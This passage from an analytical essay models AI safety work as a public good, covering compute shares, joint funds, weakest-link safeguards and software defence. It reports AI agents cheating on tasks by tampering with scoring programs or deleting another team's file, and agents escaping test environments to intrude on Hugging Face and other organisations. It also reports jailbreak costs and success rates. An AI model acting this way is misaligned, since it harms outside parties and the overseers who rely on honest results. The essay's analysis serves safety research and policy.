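When resources are split 12:12, each developer contributes 4.8, for a total of 9.6, compared with 8 in the pure game. At 18:6, the leader contributes 8.8 and the laggard 0.8, so the total is still 9.6. The laggard stops contributing when the split reaches 19.2:4.8, where the leader is four times as rich, rather than at 16:8 as in the pure game.

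Although the total is the same, the wider gap leaves the laggard with less protection. At 12:12, each developer gets 14.4 units of safety. At 18:6, the leader gets 18.4 and the laggard 10.4, because the leader's contribution counts double only for the leader. The laggard's payoff falls from about 104 to 54, while the leader's rises to 169.

The constant total depends on this particular payoff function. As long as both developers contribute, each contributes (2w − G)/3, where w is its wealth and G is the total contribution. If 1 unit of wealth passes from the laggard to the leader, the leader contributes two thirds of a unit more and the laggard two thirds less. These changes cancel only because both developers respond to wealth at the same rate.

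They might not. A developer with many customers may gain more from a better-behaved product than one with few. The last row of the table shows what happens if only the leader's own contribution counts double for itself. (At 12:12, "leader" simply means the developer with this advantage.)

| Whose own contribution counts double for itself | Total at 12:12 | Total at 16:8 | Total at 18:6 |
|---|---|---|---|
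| Neither developer's (the pure game) | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Both developers' | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Only the leader's | 8.6 | 8 | 9 |

In that last case, a wider gap lowers the total until the laggard stops contributing, because wealth is moving to the developer whose contribution responds less to it. This agrees with the earlier result that a transfer raises the total only if the recipient cares relatively more about the common good.

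How hard it is to apply published research also affects the outcome. Suppose that each developer's own contributions count double for it, but the laggard can use only half of what the leader publishes. At 18:6 the laggard now contributes 1.9 instead of 0.8, and the total rises to about 10.5. But the laggard gets only 8.1 units of safety, compared with 10.4 when it could use everything. Total spending on alignment research can therefore rise while the laggard's safety falls.

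### Safety's share of research compute

When both developers' own contributions count double and wealth is split 18:6, the leader spends 49% of its wealth on safety and the laggard 13%. When wealth is split 12:12, each spends 40%. The pure public-good game also implies that richer developers spend a larger share. This is hard to check against real developers because they seldom publish figures on their safety spending.

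On September 17, 2026, Anthropic released a figure for the share of its compute that goes to safety research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic found that safety research took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes several measures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies, including how they divide their compute.

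The 6% is a share of research and development compute only, so it excludes the compute that serves customers. IT之家 reports that Anthropic calls it a conservative estimate because it leaves out work that improves both capability and safety. This omission matters for the impure-good model because research with a large private benefit is more likely to fall into that mixed category.

Anthropic also left out the compute that runs safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model. In the example accounts in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), classifiers use 4% of a developer's compute, as much as all research that does not advance capabilities.

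Reports of the disclosure disagree about what another figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 and Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, give it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-led research of any kind. If IT之家 and Park are right, safety's share of compute was twice as large in AI-led research as in research overall.

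Data from one week at one company cannot show whether safety's share of compute rises with wealth. That would take figures for the same developer at different levels of wealth, or for several developers using the same definitions. Differences in how much those developers care about safety could still hide an effect of wealth or be mistaken for one. The week may also have been unusual. For example, a large training run lowers safety's share even if the amount of safety work stays the same. Compute is also an incomplete measure of effort. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so much of its cost may be in staff.

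The 6% is close to the 5% of its compute that Anthropic contributed in the five-developer example based on Epoch AI's estimates. This is a coincidence, because the 5% is very uncertain and is a share of all compute.

The nearest figures from OpenAI measure different things. In 2023 it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). That amount was fixed, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as a developer's compute grows. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring is closer to the classifiers that Anthropic left out than to the research that it counted. Comparing 20% with Anthropic's 6% therefore does not show that OpenAI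 spends more on alignment research.

Better comparisons may become possible. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic published its methods so that other developers could use them, and that it considers compute one of the easiest inputs to verify. Park writes that an outside check would require a developer to publish its definitions of each category and let others repeat the classification on a random sample of the work.

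### Who pays into joint funds

In the pure public-good model, the richest developers would pay most and the poorer ones might pay nothing. Joint funds for outside research could test this prediction more directly than research inside the company, because a developer gets little private advantage from contributing, which makes such a fund closer to a pure public good.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The announcement included the total but not each company's share. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project, to which OpenAI committed £5.6 million in early 2026. Anthropic also supports it, but OpenAI's figure alone is not enough to tell whether richer developers gave more.

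Even a full list of the amounts companies gave would be weak evidence of how much they value shared research. The Frontier Model Forum's initial $10 million is about a thousandth of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A company could give that much just to please a government or improve its reputation.

Public money may also replace some of the developers' own spending. Guest and colleagues warn that this can happen when governments or charities fund alignment work that mainly makes products more useful, since companies already have strong reasons to do it. In the pure game, a grant financed by a tax on contributors displaces an equal amount of their spending, but the private benefit weakens this effect. Suppose own contributions count double, and a government taxes each developer 1 unit at 12:12 and spends the 2 units on safety. Each developer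 cuts its contribution from 4.8 to 4, so the total rises from 9.6 to 10, a net addition of only a fifth of the public spending.

Guest and colleagues recommend that public institutions choose work that reduces large risks by a lot relative to how much it improves products. Companies are more likely to neglect such work, so public money is less likely to replace theirs.

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

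A developer that does more safety research has to take the compute from something else. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, which makes models more powerful. His model has one developer under a regulator, so it contains no free riding. It covers how much the developer's customers lose from a contribution and how much safety improves.

The model covers the period from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

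Gan assumes a 75% probability of this at full speed, a judgment he takes from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He also works through a version of the scenario with 25%. Neither figure is estimated from data.

Some of the danger accumulates with each month a system of a given capability is in use. The rest comes with each gain in capability, however slowly it happens. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). If H is the danger accumulated over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

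Extra safety compute has diminishing returns in this model. Half of the initial safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The regulator allows customers to lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, about two months' worth. If the shares stay constant throughout the period, safety's share can rise from 5% to about 15%, while the customers' share falls from 45% to 35%.

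The developer does better if it concentrates the safety work early, because early knowledge reduces all later danger and compute is worth more to customers later, when models are better. With this timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the other version. In both versions the accumulated danger, H, falls by a little under half.

Moving compute to safety work reduces danger more when the compute comes from capability research than when it comes from customers. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, which outweighs the longer exposure to danger at each level. In Gan's main comparison, a unit taken from capability research reduces the accumulated danger by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But taking compute from capability research also delays the finished system and the services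 that customers would get from it.

The cheaper source therefore depends on how much compute customers can use once capability research ends. If they can use all the freed compute, their share rises to 95%, which makes delay expensive and customers the cheaper source. If they can use none, their share stays at 45% and capability research is cheaper. The break-even point is 63.5%.

The answer also depends on how the developer already divides its compute. Gan calculates that once capability research takes more than about 64% of the total, it becomes the cheaper source, even if customers can use all the freed compute. He applies this to Anthropic, whose 2026 accounts show at least 73% of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, though some of that may not be capability research.

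The source of the compute also affects the capability gap between developers in a race. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the period by about 0.11 months. Taking compute from customers delays no new capability, so a leader with a short lead could do it without being overtaken. But serving fewer customers reduces revenue, so the developer may be able to buy less compute later. Gan leaves this out because developers buy most of their compute well in advance. That reasoning is more plausible over 18 months than over several years.

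These results depend heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If the true productivity were less than about a sixth of that value, a unit of compute taken from customers would reduce danger more than one taken from capability research. Gan may also overstate safety's initial share of compute. He sets it at 5% of all compute, or about 9% of research compute, while Anthropic reported 6% of research compute, although its definition leaves out some safety work.

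### Whether alignment research speeds up capabilities

Alignment research that improves a product may also contribute to more dangerous systems. Guest and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. More useful models can speed up AI research, alignment projects can produce ideas that help build stronger models, and developers can divert resources meant for alignment to capability work. A partly aligned system may also be safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society.

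The advice data in *Teaching Claude Why* teaches a model why some actions are wrong, which does not obviously make the model more capable. It could do so indirectly, because people will give more work to an agent they trust, and some of that work is AI development. By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to IT之家.

The contribution game gives a rough idea of how large this side effect could be before it outweighed the extra research. At equal wealth, the private benefit raises the total from 8 to 9.6. Suppose each unit of this research also creates some danger, which developers ignore when deciding how much to contribute. The public is still better off than in the pure game if the danger cancels less than a sixth of the research's benefit.

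Guest and colleagues think the problems can be kept small enough for supporting alignment research to remain highly beneficial. One of their suggestions is to consider sharing findings only with groups that work on reducing risks when those findings could also advance capabilities. This would limit the harm but also make the findings less of a public good, and a laggard outside those groups could not use them to make its own models safer.

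A regulator that sets a minimum for safety research faces the same problem. In Gan's model, the regulator loses little by fixing the shares of compute before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities. It may also struggle to decide what counts as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify all work correctly, and would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss work that speeds up progress.

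AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a way to avoid having to separate safety research from capability research. Developers would have to publish the code and results from the compute they are required to devote to safety, with limited exceptions, and auditors would check that they did. A developer that used this compute to advance capabilities would then be giving the results to its rivals. The rule would discourage leaders from disguising capability work as safety research, but any capability gains from the research would also reach laggards and could narrow the capability gap.

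## Safeguards that are only as strong as the least careful developer

A developer that ignores published alignment research mostly makes its own product worse. Weak safeguards against misuse can also undo other developers' work, because people can take a request to another model if the first one refuses it.

Developers' safeguards include training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and running monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these safeguards.

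Suppose several models could help equally well with a cyberattack, and one of them has poor safeguards. An attacker who tries them in turn will get help from that one, so better safeguards on the others add no protection. The least careful developer then determines everyone's level of protection, as in a weakest-link good. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, makes this argument in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), but only about frontier models that an attacker can reach.

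An attacker could switch models to avoid guardrails, as people already do for legitimate reasons. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* reports that after a security breach in July 2026, the guardrails on commercial AI systems led analysts to switch to a Chinese model.

### An incident that harmed an outsider

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that they were its own. Hugging Face's security depended on OpenAI's tests, but it had no say in how OpenAI ran them.

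People at other developers asked OpenAI for more information. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the startup Thinking Machines, called for a detailed transcript. Michele Catasta, head of AI at the software company Replit, told Forlini that the whole industry should prepare for more such incidents. OpenAI promised a technical report after its review.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of its records of 141,006 test runs. The review found that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic blamed a test environment that it and a partner had wrongly believed to be cut off from the internet. It had reached two of the organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic encouraged other laboratories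 to do similar reviews.

Accidents like these fit the weakest-link model less well than misuse does. An attacker looks for the weakest safeguards, but an accident can happen at any developer, so the harms add up across all of them. The weakest-link model is still a fair approximation when one developer's agents misbehave far more often than other developers' agents, because improving the other agents hardly changes the total harm.

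### How often agents cheat

On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, which show differences of that size. One test measures how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

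The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
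| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 each did 100 of these tasks, halving Grok's cheating rate would prevent about 25 cases, while eliminating GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating would prevent fewer than one.

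Wealth does not explain the ranking well. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. But Google DeepMind, which had about two and a half times as much as SpaceXAI, made both the worst model in the test and one of the better ones, Gemini 4 Neon. The weakest link can therefore be a single model at a rich company, and it remains for as long as the company offers that model, even if its newest model is safer.

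Capability does not seem to explain cheating either. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that the researchers suspect developers' training and alignment techniques.

In the contribution game, a difference in how developers train their models could reflect how much they care about safety. The less careful developer, whose payoff is x squared times G, will match others only up to a third of its wealth, while a careful developer will go up to half. If the less careful developer has 13 units of wealth and the careful one has 11, the richer developer is the weak link, because it stops at about 4.3 units when the careful developer would have matched it up to 5.5.

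The order of the models is less certain than the spread between them. For example, the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order also changes with the test. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

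### How easily people can misuse the models

An agent that rarely cheats may still help someone who asks for something dangerous. In July 2026, FAR.AI compared safeguards against such requests by running the same attacks on four leading models. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

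Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either would cost more than $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for less than $300. Grok 4.5 failed for $58 across all the fields tested, and for $24 in cybersecurity alone. These amounts are for a low-skilled attacker using FAR.AI's tools, so an expert might do better. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, and it does not certify the two stronger models as secure.

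Gray Swan's more recent figures cover 54 models and measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% and 6.2%. But attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical-weapons safeguards after about 50 attempts, and Gemini 4 Neon's after about 12.

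Gray Swan also ran a competition from November 16 to 27 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break; 0.3% of attempts succeeded. The easiest, at 11.4%, was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL from the chipmaker Nvidia, which has plenty of compute.

Nvidia releases its Nemotron models with open weights, which make weak safeguards harder to correct. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that an older, publicly known jailbreak still worked unchanged. The developer of a closed model can respond to such a discovery by changing the system everyone uses, but the developer of an open-weight model can't patch copies people have already downloaded. If safeguards are a weakest-link good, one poorly protected open release can limit protection against whatever that model can do,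 even if its developer later becomes more careful.

These comparisons use different attacks and define success differently, so their figures cannot be combined into a single ranking. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they compare across models.

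A model can refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so more refusals are not always an improvement. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both kinds of refusal and includes a test of whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques. Refusing harmless requests has a private cost for a careful developer, because the customers it turns away can go to a less careful rival.

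### Safety policies that depend on rivals

A developer that expects a rival's safeguards to be weak has a reason to spend less on its own. In the weakest-link game at 18:6, a leader that contributed 9 units instead of matching the laggard's 3 would add no safety, and its payoff would fall from 45 to 27.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

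This is a limited form of matching the lowest level. The reasoning is the same as in the game, since safeguards achieve less when an attacker has an easier alternative. But a leader that matched the laggard would drop to 3, and OpenAI's conditions would keep the leader somewhat above that.

Other developers have written similar conditions into their policies. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent measures, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework said that the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In February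 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

Clauses like these can be reasonable for each developer and still be risky for the group, because every matched level below the highest is also an equilibrium. Suppose the laggard contributes 3, but the leader wrongly believes it contributes 2 and cuts its own contribution to just above 2. Most of the laggard's third unit now brings it no benefit, so the laggard cuts back too, and the leader's belief becomes true. Such mistakes are easy to make without an agreed way to compare safeguards. A public announcement, like the one OpenAI's clause requires, would at least give the rival a chance to correct the mistake.

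### Paying for a rival's safeguards

A leader could raise the lowest level instead of only matching it. At 18:6, the leader keeps 15 units for private use and the laggard keeps 3, so their payoffs are 45 and 9. If the leader gives the laggard 2 units, the split becomes 16:8 and the laggard will contribute 4. The leader matches this and keeps 12 units, so its payoff rises to 48 and the laggard's rises to 16.

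| Gift | Split after the gift | Safety (G) | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18:6 | 3 | 45 | 9 |
| 2 | 16:8 | 4 | 48 | 16 |
| 4 | 14:10 | 5 | 45 | 25 |
| 6 | 12:12 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

The leader does best by giving 2 units. In this game, a leader gains from giving only while it is more than twice as rich as the laggard. Larger gifts would raise safety further and help the laggard more, but would leave the leader worse off than giving 2.

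The laggard puts only half of the gift into safety and keeps the other half. Labelling the money "for safeguards" would not change this, because the laggard could spend the 2 units as instructed and withdraw 1 of the 3 it was already contributing. The leader does better if it can require the laggard to add the 2 units to its own 3. G then rises to 5, and the payoffs are 55 for the leader and 15 for the laggard. Someone would have to check what the laggard spends to enforce this condition.

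Competition is the most obvious reason for a leader to refuse. The gift raises the laggard's private use from 3 units to 4, and among AI developers private use includes better products and larger training runs. Suppose each unit the laggard keeps reduces the value of the leader's private use by half a unit. The leader's payoff is 40.5 without the gift and 40 with it, so it refuses. A gift of 1 unit would still raise its payoff, to about 41.1. If the reduction is a full unit for each unit the laggard keeps, no gift raises the leader's payoff.

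The number of laggards matters too. Suppose one leader has 18 units and two laggards have 6 each. Helping only one laggard does not raise G, because the other still contributes 3. If the leader gives each laggard 2 units, G rises to 4, but the leader's payoff falls from 45 to 40. No smaller gift would raise the leader's payoff either. Several leaders could fund the gifts together, but each would prefer the others to do it.

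A gift may also fail because the recipient is careless rather than poor. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. A developer as large as Google could presumably afford the same defences, so giving it more compute would probably do little for its safeguards.

When the laggard wants better safeguards, sharing methods has an advantage over sharing money because the leader still has the methods after sharing them. If better methods let the laggard get 1.5 units of protection from each unit it spends, it still spends 3 but G rises to 4.5. The leader's payoff becomes about 61, compared with 48 from the best unconditional gift.

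After the July incident, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of compute to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. This was a request for a transfer, though it came from an outsider harmed in the incident rather than a rival. Such a transfer would protect possible victims however careless the weakest developer is, but it would not strengthen any developer's safeguards. Software defences built by a leader can protect possible victims in the same way.

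### Whether less capable models matter

The weakest-link model treats every developer's safeguards as equally important, but an AI system with weak biology capabilities adds little biological risk even if it answers every question. The model also understates the value of the leader's safeguards, which alone determine the protection against any dangerous task that only the leader's system can help with. In those cases, spending more on safeguards than the laggard does is not a waste.

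This objection limits the weakest-link model to capabilities that developers share. It also limits the case for matching a rival's weaker safeguards, because a leader has no reason to relax its safeguards against things that the rival's model cannot do. OpenAI's clause partly reflects this, since it applies only when the rival's system is high-risk.

An attacker choosing a model has to weigh lower capability against weaker safeguards. In Gray Swan's November competition, attacks on the easiest model to break succeeded 38 times as often as attacks on the hardest. An attacker who cared only about the average help gained per attempt would prefer the easiest model unless it was less than one thirty-eighth as useful as the hardest. A patient attacker might instead make many attempts on the more capable model, especially if the weaker one can't do some tasks however many times the attacker tries.

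A lagging developer's low capability may also protect the public only for a while. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a capability that only leaders have today may soon be available with weaker safeguards. Defenders can use the delay to prepare, but the leader's safeguards can't extend that delay for long if others reach the same capability independently.

Nor are the weakest safeguards always on minor models. FAR.AI chose four leading models, and two of them failed cheaply.

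### Whether the argument serves the leaders

If everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer, it seems to follow that governments should require all developers to meet a minimum standard. Large developers may want such a rule for commercial reasons, because they can meet it more easily than their rivals can.

The game partly supports this suspicion. Suppose the leader has 18 units, the laggard has 6, and a regulator requires each to contribute at least 4. The leader keeps 14 and its payoff rises from 45 to 56. The laggard keeps only 2 and its payoff falls from 9 to 8. The leader therefore gains more from the rule than it could from any unconditional gift, at the laggard's expense. The leader would do even better under a rule strict enough to force the laggard to close, because it could then contribute 9 units alone and get a payoff of 81.

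In 2026, the White House had an unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had seen the rules while open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted them published. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Companies that write a standard can choose requirements they already meet. A standard that required developers to patch safeguards after release would exclude open-weight models.

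A rule can still be necessary even if it serves the leader's commercial interest. The minimum of 4 units in the example raises safety from 3 to 4 whatever the leader's motives are. Most of the evidence that safeguards are uneven also comes from testers that do not sell frontier models. A minimum standard would affect large companies as well as small ones. FAR.AI needed few resources to defeat the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the minimum it proposes consists entirely of defences that other developers already use.

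The design of a rule affects how its burden is shared. If the regulator only requires 5 units from each developer, the leader's payoff rises to 65 and the laggard's falls to 5. If the leader must also cover 2 of the laggard's 5 units, the payoffs are 55 and 15, and both are better off than without the rule. A leader interested only in safety should be willing to accept the second version, while one that also wants to weaken its rivals would prefer the first.

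## Software defence supplied by one leading developer

A leading developer can help repair the software that attackers target, though it can't do much about a careless rival's safeguards. Much of this software is open source, so anyone may read, use and change it. Companies and governments worldwide rely on the same open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. A repair by one developer can protect all of them, including its rivals and their customers.

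Finding flaws in shared software is close to a best-shot good. In the best-shot game, a leader more than twice as rich as the laggard always provides the good, and provides more of it as the gap widens, while rivals closer in wealth may each wait for the other to provide it. Anthropic's 2026 security projects give some evidence on whether developers behave this way.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

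Programmers often look for flaws by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. Fuzzing can reveal a flaw but can't show that none are left, because nobody can try every input. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof, which can cover all the inputs.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. Claude proved security properties of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements, which Claude proved. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had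 missed and prepared fixes for them.

A small program checks every step of such a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it. The checker also makes the result easier to share, because a laggard can run it without a model strong enough to write the proofs and without taking Anthropic's word that they are correct.

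This kind of work used to take people years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort of verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. But the seL4 proof covers whether the code does what its specification requires, while the library proofs mostly cover whether the code fails, so a library that returned a wrong answer without crashing could still pass.

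The library proofs are also limited to 239 particular test programs, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of a Linux system on a RISC-V processor, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs don't cover code that those tests never reach, and most personal computers and servers use other processors. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. They think the hard part is now deciding what to prove.

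### A flaw in HAWK

Finding a single flaw can also benefit everyone, as with HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a browser check that it is connected to the real website. HAWK's designers meant it to resist attacks by quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes now in use. It was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST and had survived two years of expert review.

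Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one researcher, working with the model Claude Mythos Preview, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave practical guidance. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the result on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to DoNews' *Claude发现HAWK后量子签名漏洞致其退出NIST标准*.

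Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no user had to change anything. Finding the flaw kept people from later depending on a scheme weaker than its designers believed. A second team that found the same flaw would only have confirmed it.

Finding the flaw cost about one hundred-thousandth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Any large developer could have paid that, so wealth alone is unlikely to explain who found it. A model capable of finding the flaw was probably harder to obtain than the money.

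When the leader has 14 units of wealth and the laggard has 10, either may provide the best-shot good if both are equally productive. But if the leader's greater capability lets it produce 1.5 units of safety per unit spent, it can spend 7 units to supply 10.5, for a payoff of 73.5. Relying on the laggard's 5 would give it a payoff of only 70, so the leader provides the good regardless of what the laggard does. The leader is sure to provide it once the ratio of its wealth to the laggard's, multiplied by the ratio of their productivities, exceeds 2. Modest leads in compute and capability can therefore be enough in combination to ensure that the leader provides the good, even if neither would be enough alone.

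### Waiting and duplication between near-equals

Two developers that can't see each other's plans may both wait, or both do the same work. Suppose that each has 12 units of resources, and that a project takes 6 units, produces 6 units of safety, and has no value if left unfinished. A developer's payoff is the resources it has left multiplied by the safety produced. If it does the project, it gets 6 times 6, or 36. If it leaves the project to the other developer, it gets 12 times 6, or 72, if the other does it and nothing otherwise.

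If each developer expects the other to do the project with a probability of one half, waiting is worth 36 on average, the same as doing it. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to choose at random, with a one-in-four chance that neither does the project and the same chance that both do. At 18:6 this coordination problem disappears, because the project would take everything the laggard has, and the leader knows that it has to do the work itself.

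Publishing plans or results would prevent some of the duplication. The security firm Trail of Bits publishes completed work in *Issues found*, a list of flaws in open-source projects with links to proposed fixes. But public plans don't stop developers from waiting for each other to do the work, since announcing a project gives a rival a reason to leave it alone.

### Who supplied the defence

Anthropic supplied more software defence as its models improved. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (February 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries. Anthropic then used Claude Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing, which searched for flaws on behalf of partner organisations and in open-source software. *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the model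 had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects by late May. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models.

This growth is consistent with the best-shot prediction but doesn't confirm it. Anthropic's models became more capable in absolute terms, and a developer with better tools might supply more defence even if its lead over rivals stayed the same.

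Anthropic was not the only provider. Google introduced Big Sleep, an agent for finding flaws, in 2024, and Microsoft announced in April 2025 that its Security Copilot had helped find 20 flaws in the software that starts up computers, according to SC Media. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* that OpenAI planned to limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first. Early access can give defenders time to prepare, but the organisations that the developer selects benefit first.

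Public-good models never firmly predicted that only one of OpenAI and Anthropic would supply software defence, because neither has twice the other's compute or revenue. Each developer also has its own reasons to do security work. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and each had to persuade investors that its business was sound and governments that its AI models were safe.

Several providers can also be useful, because software contains thousands of flaws and different searches may find different ones. On CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, the best models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Suppose a leader's model finds 85 of 100 flaws and a laggard's finds 20. If their successes are independent, the laggard's model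 finds only about 3 that the leader's missed. If the laggard's model also finds 85, it adds about 13. A second search by a nearly equal model is therefore worth more than the best-shot rule implies, unless both models miss the same flaws.

Formal verification shows the same pattern. Eight days after Anthropic and Theorem published their results, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a proof by two other companies that covers an entire program running on Linux on x86 processors, which are much more widely used than RISC-V. This work extended what defenders could prove rather than repeating the earlier results.

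### Checking and installing the fixes

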